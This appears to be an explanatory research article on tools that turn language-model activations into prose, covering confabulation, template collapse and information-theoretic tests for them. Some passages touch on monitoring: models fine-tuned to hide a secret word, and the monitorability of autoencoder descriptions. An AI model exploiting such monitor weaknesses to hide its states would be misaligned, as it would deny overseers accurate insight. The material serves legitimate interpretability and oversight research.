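# Confabulation and template collapse in generated descriptions of model activations

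## Turning activations into text, and how the text goes wrong

Interpretability research studies what happens inside neural networks. Some interpretability tools take a list of numbers that a language model computes while reading a text, and use a second language model to describe those numbers in a few sentences of prose. Researchers have published such tools since 2024. In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic reported using one in pre-deployment audits of its models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

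A generated description of a model's activations can be fluent and still be wrong. It may assert details that the original text doesn't support, which is called confabulation, or it may stay much the same whatever the activations are, which is called template collapse. Both failures are easier to understand if you know where activations come from and how a language model can take them as input.

### What an activation is

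A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers called the token's embedding. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it, partly by drawing on the vectors at earlier positions. The model uses the vector from the last layer to compute a probability for every possible next token. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. The model that computes the activation is the target model, and the text it is processing is the source text.

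An activation can hold much more than its own token because the layers mix in information from earlier positions. Chalnev's *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* (2026), an interim report on a tool for describing activations, notes that descriptions of activations at full stops often read like summaries of the sentence just finished. One would expect this if the target model stores a summary of the sentence there.

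The numbers in an activation have no labels, though, and older methods can supply only a limited set. A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to answer one fixed question, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into a weighted sum of directions from a learned dictionary, and someone then has to work out what each direction represents. A verbaliser is a language model that receives an activation and writes text about it. Researchers use verbalisers because they can write anything that language can express, but that includes false descriptions of the activation.

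### How a verbaliser receives an activation

The verbaliser is a language model, which normally takes text as input. To give it an activation, researchers write a prompt containing a placeholder token and replace that token's embedding with the activation. The other tokens keep their usual embeddings. The verbaliser then generates text in the ordinary way, by repeatedly computing probabilities for the next token, sampling one and appending it. The prompt never includes the source text, so anything the verbaliser gets right about that text must come from the activation or from a good guess.

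Early methods involved no training. In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) took a vector from one run of a model and patched it over a placeholder in a second run, using a prompt designed to make the model spell out what the vector contained. When they took the vector for the last token of "Alexander the Great" from successively later layers, the text referred first to Great Britain, then to the Great Depression, and only later to Alexander. In *SelfIE*, Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) put one activation over five consecutive placeholders, at the third layer rather than at the embedding, and prompted the model to summarise the "message".

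Untrained patching now serves mostly as a baseline. A model that hasn't been trained to read a vector from the middle of a network in place of a word tends to read it badly, so question-answering verbalisers are trained to do this. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how LatentQA, a method from Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, fine-tunes the verbaliser on triplets of an activation, a question and an answer. Researchers give the target model an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and collect activations from the conversation. They then ask the verbaliser about the assistant's tone, and the instruction determines the correct answer.

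Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, broadened this training to about a million examples. They added yes-or-no classification questions and the task of predicting the tokens just before or after the activation. The result is an activation oracle, a verbaliser that takes one or more activations together with any question in plain language. Its prompt states which layer the activations came from, then has a row of placeholders, then the question. The injection differs slightly from simple replacement. At layer 1 the oracle already holds some vector *h* at the placeholder, and the researchers add the activation *v* to it, rescaled to the same length:

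h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Karvonen and colleagues add activations rather than replace them outright, because replacement made the norm of the activations grow excessively during training. Oracles do extract some information from activations. In one test, on models trained in earlier work to hint at a secret word without stating it, the oracle produced the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Most of its answers were still wrong, and Karvonen and colleagues point out that an oracle frequently answers even when its confidence is low, because nobody trained it to express doubt.

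### Natural language autoencoders

Training on questions requires known answers, which researchers have only for things they planted themselves or can read off the source text. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) doesn't need these answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) pair the verbaliser with a reconstructor, another model that reads the description and tries to rebuild the activation from it. The description counts as good if the rebuilt vector is close to the original.

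In one round, the target model reads a passage, and the researchers record an activation *h* (for the Claude models, from a layer about two-thirds of the way up). They scale it by a fixed constant and insert it at the placeholder, and the verbaliser writes a description *z* of four or five short snippets. In their open-model versions, the constant makes the vector far longer than a normal embedding, and they suspect that the extra length helps it pass more or less intact through the early layers to depths where the verbaliser can read it. The reconstructor is a copy of the target model, cut off after the layer that *h* came from. It reads *z* inside a fixed prompt, and a learned affine map (multiply by a matrix, add a constant vector) turns its last internal vector into ĥ, a guess at *h*.

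Training minimises the squared distance between the two vectors, averaged over many activations and over the descriptions that the verbaliser samples for each:

L = E ‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with descriptions as inputs and activations as targets. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, because its output is a string of sampled words and no gradient flows back through the sampling. Its reward is based on the negative of the reconstructor's squared error. The researchers first rescale every activation to length 1. The squared distance between two such vectors is 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, so the error depends only on their directions.

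A raw error means little without something to compare it with. NLA research therefore reports the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E ‖h − ĥ‖² / E ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation, and the denominator is the error of a baseline that returns h̄ for every input. If the baseline has an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor has an error of 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 0.7. A score of 0 means the reconstructor only matches the baseline's error, and a score of 1 means it recovers the activations perfectly.

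Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found training unstable when both parts began as plain copies of the target model, because the verbaliser wrote nonsense. So they first fine-tune both parts on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of source texts. That alone brings the FVE to roughly 0.3 or 0.4, and the reinforcement stage raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty for drifting from the starting style keeps the text readable. The loss itself does not require the text to be readable or true. Chalnev independently arrived at nearly the same design.

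### Four ways for a description to fail

Here is an invented source text. "On Saturday the Harbour Theatre Guild held its annual awards in Bristol. Priya Nair hosted. The prize for best director went to Tomasz Kowal, whose sister collected it because he was in hospital." The activation comes from the last token. Four unsatisfactory descriptions of it might run like this:

| Failure | Description | What is wrong |
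|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | "Report on a theatre awards night with Daniel Marsh as host" | The host was Priya Nair |
| Template collapse | "The text describes an event" | Other activations bring back the same sentence |
| Hedging | "Possibly news or fiction, perhaps about a person, an occasion or some other matter" | Almost any text would fit |
| Omission | "Report on theatre awards in Bristol, with a prize for best director" | The winner's absence is missing |

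A confabulation is a specific, fluent claim that the source text contradicts or does not support. The invented text contradicts the description's mention of Daniel Marsh. Placing the ceremony in a hotel ballroom would also be a confabulation, because the text neither supports nor contradicts that detail. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, distinguish the two cases by breaking a description into single claims and marking each as supported, contradicted or unsupported.

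It makes sense to check each claim separately because one description can contain both supported and unsupported claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took an activation from Claude Opus 4.6 at the end of a line of verse about a man who grabs a carrot. The description pointed to "rabbit" as the coming rhyme, and the researchers had independent evidence for this. They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the target model along the difference between the two vectors. This changed the rhyme about half the time. The description also quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the verse and has no comparable evidence to support it.

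Template collapse means that the descriptions do not depend on the activation, so a single description cannot show it. "The text describes an event" could be one vague result from a verbaliser that does better elsewhere, and it is collapse only if the verbaliser says the same thing about a recipe and a tax form. Verbalisers sample their words at random, so a collapsed one may still vary its wording, writing "an event takes place" on one run and "the passage recounts an occasion" on the next, regardless of the activation. A shared layout does not imply collapse either. Nearly all NLA descriptions consist of short paragraphs under topic headings, a habit left over from the summaries used at the start of training, but their contents can still track the activation closely. The test for collapse is how much the text reveals about which activation produced it, which information theory can quantify.

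A hedged description, like the one in the table, avoids error by ruling out almost nothing. A description can express honest uncertainty and still be informative. For example, "an awards ceremony, for theatre or perhaps film" excludes nearly every text. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) rewarded an NLA for true claims and penalised it for false ones. When they did this throughout a long training run, the descriptions became "vague and hedgy".

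Omission is the hardest of the four to establish. Tomasz Kowal's stay in hospital is in the source text, but the activation at the last token may or may not retain it, and if it doesn't, the verbaliser is right to leave it out. A blind spot is content that is present in the activation but that a particular verbaliser fails to report, so showing one requires a second instrument. Chalnev used a linear probe. The target model was given simple arithmetic problems such as "4 * 7 =", and the verbaliser described the activation at the space where the answer was due. Across 50 problems with two-digit answers, it never gave the exact answer and mostly produced a few numbers, such as 5, 10, 12 and 15, whatever the problem. The probe, applied to activations from the same position, recovered the first digit every time, so the verbaliser missed at least part of an answer that was present. This is also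 a small template collapse, confined to numbers, since the verbaliser's descriptions otherwise varied a great deal with the input.

### Why confabulation and collapse need separate tests

In template collapse, the generated text does not depend on the activation, whereas in confabulation it makes false claims. The evidence does not support treating these as two degrees of the same problem, since a verbaliser can avoid either one and still have the other.

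One of Chalnev's source texts was a word problem in which Alice gives apples to Bob, but the description had Sarah giving away marbles. It kept the structure of a female character handing over countable objects but got the particulars wrong. The descriptions in the same project were still specific enough to identify their activations. When Chalnev turned each one back into a vector, its nearest match in a pool of 1,000 activations was the right one 95.7% of the time. In an example from Lek and colleagues, the source text explains that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description also concerns somebody's "actual full name", but it supplies Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. A collapsed verbaliser would not produce a description this close to its source, in which even the invented surnames resemble the real one.

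In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) used the reconstructor of one publicly released NLA to test which of two descriptions yields a vector closer to the true activation. The genuine description yielded the closer vector in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations, but in only 60.2% of comparisons with near-copies in which a single claim had been falsified. The second result is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected by chance, because that part of the test covered only 35 conversations and had a standard error of 6.7 points. Denamganaï also assumed that the verbaliser's own text was true, so the experiment does not measure how often descriptions are false. The results suggest that a description can reliably identify its activation even if any single claim in it has little effect on the reconstructed vector.

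The opposite extreme is text that is always true but uninformative. Denamganaï's example is "the model is processing text", which is true of every activation. A verbaliser that wrote only such sentences would pass any fact-check. Denamganaï scores the informativeness of a statement as −log μ, where μ is the share of activations that the statement is true of. The example has a μ of 1, so its score is 0.

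A collapsed verbaliser can also give false descriptions. If one answered every activation with "a theatre awards night with Daniel Marsh as host", it would be entirely wrong on nearly all texts. On the invented text from Bristol it would get everything right except the name, and a reader who tried the tool only on that text would be impressed.

### Why the failures are hard to see

A verbaliser is a language model, so it can produce plausible text whether or not the activation supports it. Chen and colleagues noticed this in the untrained setting. If the output is "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the activation may have encoded the whole statement, or it may have encoded only "Mount Everest", with the model adding the rest as a likely continuation. They proposed scoring each word by its probability with the activation in place minus its probability without it. A word that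 the model would have produced anyway scores near zero. Ghandeharioun and colleagues similarly warn that, in their method, the computation after the patch can add information that the vector did not contain.

Training does not remove the problem, which may be worse in a capable verbaliser. In its summary of the work on activation oracles, Anthropic imagines a target model that has picked up several clues that a user is Irish but has never drawn that conclusion. An oracle that reads the clues could draw it and report it as something the target model had worked out. Chalnev raises the same worry about arithmetic, where a verbaliser that recovers the problem from the activation might solve it while writing. In both cases the conclusion is correct, which makes the error very difficult to notice. The question put to an oracle can also prompt confabulation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked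 an oracle they had trained to account for a response about bypassing electronic locks, and it produced a confident story about how memorable a brand name was. They find such inventions harder to interpret than those of an NLA, because the oracle can build on cues in the question.

These problems matter because nobody can look up what an activation contains. The numbers are all available, but the tool is supposed to find out what they mean. Researchers therefore rely on indirect checks, such as whether the vector can be reconstructed from the description. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that successful reconstruction shows only that the description holds enough information to recover the vector, and a false description may hold enough too.

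The source text is the other substitute, and the definition of confabulation above depends on it. It works well for the name of a host, but less well for claims about what the target model is doing with the text, which are the claims people most want from these tools. For example, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Descriptions of the activations kept referring to Russian well before the reply began, and often before the prompt had given any plausible cue. In one case, the references appeared before the word "vodka". A strict comparison with the source text up to that point would have marked those early references as unsupported. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues followed them up and found faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated replies, so the references had been tracking something real in the model.

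## Measuring whether descriptions change with the activation

An investigator can test for template collapse without knowing what any activation contains. The test needs only a set of activations that should produce different descriptions and a way to measure whether the descriptions differ. It makes sense to run it early, because there is little point in checking a description's claims one by one if the text doesn't depend on the activation.

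### Setting up the comparison

The investigator begins by choosing conditions, which are sets of activations whose descriptions should differ in content. Four source texts could be enough to start with: the theatre awards report, a recipe, tax instructions and a chess commentary. Everything else should stay the same, including the layer, the kind of token (the last full stop, say), the verbaliser's prompt and the sampling settings. With an activation oracle, the question has to stay the same too. If the investigator asks about cooking in one condition and tax in another, the answers will differ even when the oracle ignores the activation. Blank and random inputs can serve as extra conditions, but they test what a verbaliser writes when there is nothing to read, which is a separate question.

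A stricter design keeps the text fixed and varies the target model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports tests on twelve fine-tuned models, three for each of four base models. Each fine-tuned model hints at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it. The three models that share a base model read the same chat template and user message, so a consistent difference between the descriptions of their activations at those positions must come from the models' weights. The researchers used NLA verbalisers made for the base models, without retraining them. Across the twelve models, the descriptions contained the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions.

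A hit rate like this needs to be compared with how often descriptions of the "moon" model mention ships. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) includes a grid of such rates for a verbaliser that receives the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's. Each row is a fine-tuned model, each column is the word associated with one of the models, and each cell gives the percentage of that row's descriptions that contain the word. The diagonal shows the hit rates, and the other cells show the false positive rates. If the verbaliser had collapsed, every row would have looked the same. False positives were rare, except that "book" and "song" appeared in descriptions of many of the models. Finding "book" in a description is therefore weak evidence about which model it describes, even when "book" is the right word.

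The same logic applies to tools that don't write prose. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that ranks a list of candidate phrases by how well each fits an activation. One of its checks keeps the list fixed and swaps the activation to see whether the ranking changes.

Verbalisers sample their words, so one description per condition isn't enough. The investigator draws ten or more in each condition and groups them all by meaning. For example, "An event takes place" and "the passage recounts an occasion" go in the same group, while "a theatre awards night" goes in a different one. The sorter, whether a person or another language model, shouldn't know which condition a description came from. The investigator can sort by topic, which puts "hosted by Priya Nair" and "hosted by Daniel Marsh" in one group, or by the people named, which separates them. Merging groups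 can only lower the measured dependence on the activation, so a coarse sort is the cautious option, but the investigator should settle the rule before looking at the results.

### Collapse entropy and the entropy identity

Let X be the condition and Z the group that a description falls into. Entropy measures how unpredictable Z is:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

The sum runs over the groups. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit, and one bit is the unpredictability of a fair coin toss. Here p(z) is the pooled share of group z, found by averaging its share in each of the C conditions:

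p(z) = (1/C) Σ p(z|x)

With this p(z), H(Z) is the collapse entropy. A value near zero means that the verbaliser keeps producing the same text whatever the condition.

A reported collapse figure should always come with its formula, because published measures differ. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), for example, studies models that solve problems with checkable answers, and measures collapse separately for each problem. Its measure is exp(H), where H is the entropy, in natural-log units, of the distribution over distinct correct solutions. This gives an effective number of solutions, which is 4 for four equally likely solutions and 1 for a single solution. Whether a fall in this number counts as partial collapse depends on a threshold that the researchers set in advance. By this measure, a verbaliser that always wrote the same text for a given activation would have collapsed completely,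 even if each activation got a different text.

Collapse entropy mixes two things that a standard identity separates:

H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X)

The conditional entropy H(Z|X) measures how much the verbaliser's descriptions vary within a condition, averaged over conditions. The mutual information I(X;Z) measures how much a reader learns about the condition from the description. It is zero under template collapse, which means that the descriptions have the same distribution in every condition.

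Suppose there are four equally weighted conditions and four possible texts. The last column of the table gives the success rate of a reader who sees one description and makes the best possible guess at its condition.

| Behaviour of the verbaliser | Collapse entropy H(Z) | Variation within a condition | Input dependence I(X;Z) | Condition identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One text, always | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 25% |
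| All four texts equally likely in every condition | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits | 25% |
| A different fixed text for each condition | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits | 100% |
| The condition's own text 70% of the time, each other text 10% | 2 bits | 1.36 bits | 0.64 bits | 70% |

For the verbaliser that is right 70% of the time, the variation within a condition is −0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 3 × 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 1.36 bits. Subtracting this from 2 bits leaves 0.64 bits.

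A collapse entropy near zero establishes collapse, but a high one doesn't rule it out, because the verbaliser that picks among four texts at random has the same collapse entropy as the one that identifies every condition perfectly. Variation within a condition isn't enough on its own either, since it is zero for both the single-text verbaliser and the perfect one. Of the three measures, only I(X;Z) distinguishes the perfect verbaliser from both of the others.

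Some checks on activation oracles measure only how much the answers vary for a single activation, so they can't detect template collapse. Torrielli (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, sampled twenty answers from an oracle and used their agreement to measure its confidence. For free-text answers, this was the best calibrated of the five methods he compared. But a collapsed oracle with one stock answer would give that answer all twenty times and so appear fully confident. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) documents a related problem in oracles fine-tuned on models with a hidden concept. At the position where the oracle gives its answer, the fine-tuned oracles often had much lower entropy than the original, and in some settings they confidently chose the wrong word, so entropy alone would not have reliably revealed the errors.

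The mutual information is at most log₂ C, or 2 bits for four conditions. It also measures only differences between the conditions. A result near zero would be alarming if the conditions were four kinds of document, but if they were four paragraphs from the same tax form, it might only mean that the sorting was too coarse to separate them.

### Scoring every description under every activation

In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) used this identity to define template collapse in the reasoning that language models write before they act. They trained the models with reinforcement learning on tasks such as the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They define template collapse as high variation within an input combined with low mutual information, which means the reasoning looks varied but no longer depends on the problem. They call reasoning that is both repetitive and independent of the problem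 low-entropy collapse. For a verbaliser, both patterns count as template collapse because the text doesn't depend on the activation in either case.

Long reasoning traces are hard to sort into groups, so Wang and colleagues use the model's own probabilities. They sample G traces for each of P prompts, then cross-score them, which means computing the log-probability of every trace under every prompt. To do this, they feed the model the finished trace and add up the log-probabilities of its tokens. If the reasoning depends on the prompt, a trace should be more probable under the prompt that produced it than under the others.

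They summarise the scores in two main ways. Retrieval accuracy is the share of traces whose own prompt gives them the highest probability. Under complete collapse it falls to chance, 1/P, which is 1.56% for 64 prompts. The other summary estimates the mutual information by comparing a trace's probability under its own prompt with its average probability over all of them:

Î = average of [log p(z|xᵢ) − log (1/P) Σⱼ p(z|xⱼ)]

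Here trace z came from prompt xᵢ, and the sum runs over all P prompts. The difference is zero if every prompt makes the trace equally probable. Wang and colleagues usually divide the difference by the number of tokens in the trace. To monitor training, they also standardise the result and smooth it over time.

In Wang and colleagues' training runs without any countermeasure, the input-dependence scores fell well before task success did, while the entropy within each input stayed high. Across runs with different training settings, one version of the mutual-information score had a rank correlation of +0.39 with task success, while the entropy measures had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14. Two Sokoban runs differed in which prompts were kept for training. The first had an entropy of 5.31, a retrieval accuracy of 47% and a peak success rate of 29%. The second had a lower entropy, 1.47, but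 a retrieval accuracy of 89% and a success rate of 44%. Wang and colleagues attribute the collapse to weak reward signals in training. A correlation of +0.39 is moderate, so their results are stronger evidence against relying on entropy than for reading much into any particular value of the mutual-information score.

An investigator can apply the same procedure to a verbaliser, with activations in place of prompts. For a description z sampled from activation hᵢ, they put another activation hⱼ at the placeholder, keep the rest of the prompt unchanged, and compute log p(z|hⱼ). Suppose there are four activations, and a description has a log-probability of −40 under its own and −46 under each of the others. The log of the average probability is about −41.38, which is 1.38 nats (natural-log units), or 1.99 bits, below the description's log-probability under its own activation. This is almost the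 2-bit maximum for four activations. If the log-probability were −40 under all four, the difference would be 0. With 64 activations and four descriptions of each, the full calculation takes 256 × 64 = 16,384 scorings. Each scoring is a single pass through the verbaliser, which takes much less compute than generating a new description.

Wang and colleagues tested their scores on the reasoning of agents, so their correlations with task success don't show how well the scores would predict the quality of a description. The calculation still applies, but they note that it gives a true mutual information only if the scoring probabilities match the ones that generated the text. An investigator should therefore sample at temperature 1, which leaves the verbaliser's probabilities unchanged, or apply any sampling adjustment when scoring too. A reader who expects bits per description could also mistake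 a per-token score for collapse, since 1.38 nats divided by a hundred tokens is only 0.0138 nats per token.

Cross-scoring and sorting by meaning are both worth computing because they can give different results. If a verbaliser writes "the text describes an event" for recipes and "the passage describes an event" for tax forms, cross-scoring will detect that the wording depends on the activation, but sorting by meaning will put both sentences in one group. The wording carries information about the activation, but not in a form that a reader could use.

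Collapse can also be partial. Wang and colleagues prove that if a model draws a share α of its output from a template that ignores the input, the mutual information falls to at most (1 − α) times its former value. The verbaliser in the table that is right 70% of the time behaves as if it wrote the condition's own text 60% of the time and otherwise picked one of the four texts at random. Its mutual information could be at most 60% of 2 bits, or 1.2 bits, but is only 0.64 bits because a reader can't tell which descriptions were random picks. Templates that resemble real content therefore reduce mutual information more than obviously empty ones do. If the verbaliser had instead written "the text describes an event" in that 40% of cases, readers could have set those descriptions aside, and the mutual information would have been the full 1.2 bits.

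Retrieval results can be turned into bits as well. By a standard result called Fano's inequality, picking out the right one of M equally likely activations with error rate e requires at least

log₂ M − h(e) − e log₂(M − 1)

bits of information, where h(e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability e. For four conditions and an error rate of 30%, this gives 0.64 bits, the same as the value in the table. Chalnev's test, in which descriptions led back to the right activation among 1,000 in 95.7% of cases, implies at least 9.3 bits out of a possible 10. That rules out general template collapse, although it is compatible with the local collapse in his arithmetic problems. Denamganaï quotes Chalnev's own reading of the result, which is that it mostly confirms "that the cycle is working, not that the descriptions are good". Linear probes also did better than Chalnev's verbaliser at classifying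 the same activations.

### Errors in the measurement

Small samples make the mutual information look larger than it is. Even if a verbaliser ignores its input, ten descriptions from each condition won't fall into the four groups in exactly the same proportions, and the calculation treats the accidental differences as information. When the true value is zero, the average excess is roughly

(C − 1)(K − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

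for C conditions, K groups and N descriptions in total. With four conditions, four groups and ten descriptions per condition, that comes to 0.16 bits, a quarter of the 0.64 in the worked example. With a hundred descriptions per condition it drops to 0.016.

The problem becomes extreme if the investigator skips the sorting and treats every distinct wording as its own group. Forty free-text descriptions will usually have forty different wordings, so each wording occurs in only one condition and appears to identify that condition perfectly. The calculation then returns the maximum of 2 bits, even for a verbaliser that has collapsed completely.

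A permutation test guards against both errors. The investigator shuffles the condition labels among the descriptions, recomputes the mutual information, and repeats this about a thousand times. The shuffled values show what chance alone produces with this number of descriptions and groups. If the real value isn't clearly higher than the shuffled values, the data contain no evidence of input dependence. In the example with forty different wordings, every shuffle also gives 2 bits, so the original 2 bits are not evidence of input dependence. When a condition contains several activations, the shuffle should move all the descriptions of an activation together. Otherwise the peculiarities of one activation can be mistaken for an effect of the condition.

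Shared formatting can make descriptions look collapsed when they are not. NLA descriptions nearly always have the same layout, so sorting them by layout puts nearly all of them in one group. Shared headings also lower a per-token score, because they add tokens that are equally probable under every activation. The choice of token positions can have a similar effect. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* gives an example from Qwen2.5, a chat model whose template puts a fixed system message at the start of each prompt. Reading the usual positions, 0 to 10, would have produced twenty copies of the same description. This repetition would have been correct, because an activation depends only on its own token and earlier ones, so within a given model the activations at those positions are the same whatever the user writes.

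Correct formatting can also hide collapse, so it is not evidence that a model is responding to its input. Wang and colleagues tested whether checking that the output followed the required format could replace the mutual-information scores. They found runs with nearly perfect formatting whose output depended little on the input.

The decoding method also affects the measurement. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, so it can return the same text every time even when that text is only somewhat more probable than the alternatives. For example, a verbaliser might, in each of four conditions, give a probability of 60% to "the text describes an event" and 40% to a text specific to that condition. If greedy decoding returns the event sentence every time, the collapse entropy and the mutual information are both zero. Sampling from the same verbaliser gives a mutual information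 of 0.8 bits.

A model's ratings of its own states can also collapse onto a few values, with no verbaliser involved. In *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) ran 40 ten-turn conversations with a small Llama model and asked it at each turn to rate its happiness, interest, focus or impulsiveness from 0 to 9. With greedy decoding, the model used an average of only 1.1 to 3.9 of the ten values, depending on the concept, and the entropy of its ratings was 0.03 to 1.10 bits. Sampling raised the entropy to between 0.68 and 2.05 bits. The researchers then averaged the ten digits, weighting each by the probability the model gave it, and the entropy of this continuous rating was 3.1 to 3.7 bits.

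That last comparison isn't quite like for like, because the entropy of a ten-point scale can't exceed 3.32 bits, whereas the entropy of a continuous rating depends on how finely one divides it. Better evidence is that the probability-weighted ratings had rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.76 with the scores of linear probes the researchers had trained for the four concepts. The model's probabilities tracked something that its greedy answers mostly didn't show. An investigator who gets identical greedy descriptions from a verbaliser should therefore sample more descriptions, or use cross-scoring, before concluding that the verbaliser has collapsed.

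Exact-duplicate counts have the opposite weakness, because they miss templates that are reworded. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) trained verbalisers to reconstruct a source text from its last activation and reported two rates. The within-output rate is the share of outputs in which at least half of the four-token sequences are repeats. The cross-output rate is the share of outputs identical to the output for another input. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as both the source of the activations and the verbaliser, four rounds of preference training raised the within-output rate from 0.6% to 28.4%, while the cross-output rate fell from 0.1% to zero. With a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, the within-output rate rose from 0.3% to 55.5%, and the cross-output rate stayed close to zero.

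The two rates measure different faults. A text that keeps repeating "Carl Reiner hosted the awards" is badly written but specific to its input. Zhao and colleagues consider duplication across inputs more serious, and they take its near absence as a sign that their verbalisers hadn't fallen back on generic text. But the count covers only exact matches, so a verbaliser that reworded "an event takes place" each time would score 0%. The question-answering results are better evidence. A separate model answered questions about the gist of the source from the reconstructed text alone. Its score for the Llama verbaliser rose from 0.415 to 0.593 over the same training, an increase that generic text could hardly have produced.

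### Hard-negative separation

The theatre report, the recipe, the tax instructions and the chess commentary all have different topics, so a verbaliser that reported only the topic would identify every one of them and score the full 2 bits. Testing for finer content requires hard negatives, which are comparison items that differ from the true one only in the detail under test.

Lek and colleagues built such a test from pairs of similar source texts. Their illustration is "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", with the question "Who lent the book?" A judge, which is a language model that can't see the source text, reads a description and gives a probability to each of the two possible answers. It does this once with the description of the right text (the matched description) and once with the description of its near-twin (the hard negative). The hard-negative separation compares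 the probabilities that it gives to the correct answer y:

separation = ln [ p(y | matched description) / p(y | hard negative) ]

If both descriptions say only that somebody lent a book, the judge can do no better than 50% with either one, and the separation is ln 1 = 0. If one names Alice as the lender and the other names Bob, the judge might give the correct answer a probability of 90% with one description and 10% with the other. The separation is then ln 9, or about 2.2 nats.

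Lek and colleagues made the 658 pairs by taking short texts from twelve classification datasets, matching each with a similarly worded text, and writing a question whose answer differs between the two. They put each question to the judge with the answers in both orders, to cancel any preference for the first option. They then tracked the separation while training NLAs for three open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. The separation was between about 0.6 and 1.1 nats at the start of reinforcement learning, and rose to between 1.2 and 2.4 within a few hundred updates.

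These figures are easier to interpret as odds. Each pair has only two candidate answers, and each text's description serves once as the matched description and once as the hard negative. The separation, averaged over a pair, therefore equals the average log-odds the judge gives the correct answer after reading the matched description. The starting range corresponds to typical odds of 2 to 1 to 3 to 1 in favour of the correct answer, and the later range to odds of 3 to 1 to 11 to 1. The descriptions already contained information beyond the topic before reinforcement learning began, and much more of it later.

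Lek and colleagues also split the separation into two parts, both measured against the judge's answer without a description, which was at chance (50%) on every pair. The matched gain is how much the right description improves the judge's answer, and it grew from 0.19–0.29 nats to 0.31–0.49. The mismatch penalty is how much the near-twin's description worsens it, and it grew from 0.44–0.83 nats to 0.91–1.86. Most of the rise in separation thus came from the penalty. Lek and colleagues caution that a larger separation can reflect more useful matched descriptions, more misleading hard negatives, or both.

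Some of this imbalance is built into the scale. A judge that starts at 50% can at most double the probability of the correct answer, so the matched gain can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The penalty has no upper limit, so a few cases in which the judge becomes very sure of the wrong answer can raise the average a lot. The matched gain rose from roughly 27–42% of its maximum to 45–71%. That is a clear improvement, but the later descriptions still left the judge unsure or wrong on a fair number of questions.

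Either model could be responsible for a low separation. The activation at the last token may no longer contain information about who lent the book, so even a perfect verbaliser would score zero on that pair. Descriptions with a high separation can still contain invented claims, because the judge needs only enough correct detail to choose between two answers. In the same training runs, the share of unsupported or contradicted claims rose along with the separation.

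## Control runs that separate reading from guessing

A verbaliser's descriptions can change with the activation and still be mostly guesswork. It might read a person's name from the activation and fill in everything else from what it learned in training about people with such names. Measures of input dependence would still be high, because different names lead to different descriptions. An investigator can find out where the rest comes from by removing one source of information at a time and checking what the verbaliser still writes.

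### The control inputs

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) trained a target model on biographies of invented people whose details don't fit the usual associations of their names. One of them, Mohammad Aziz, comes from France. Suppose the source text is "My name is Mohammad Aziz", and an investigator asks the verbaliser which country he comes from. A sound verbaliser reports what the activation holds, a collapsed one ignores the activation, and a guessing one reads the name and answers from its own general knowledge.

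The table lists the answers to expect if the activation holds what the target model learned, and if the target model also learned that a person named Ingrid Larsen comes from Peru.

| Input at the placeholder | Sound | Collapsed | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real activation | France | United States | Pakistan |
| No activation | Can't tell | United States | United States |
| A random vector of equal length | Can't tell | United States | United States |
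| The average activation | Can't tell | United States | United States |
| An activation from another prompt, "My name is Ingrid Larsen" | Peru | United States | Norway |
| An activation from another model, which read the same text but not the biographies | Pakistan | United States | Pakistan |

With no activation inserted, the placeholder keeps its ordinary embedding, and the output shows what the question and the verbaliser's training produce on their own. A random vector shows the effect of inserting something without content. Its length has to match a real activation's, because a longer vector has a stronger effect on the layers that follow. But a random direction resembles no real activation, and that unfamiliarity may itself affect the verbaliser's output. The average activation is a more realistic control because it keeps the component that all of a model's activations share.

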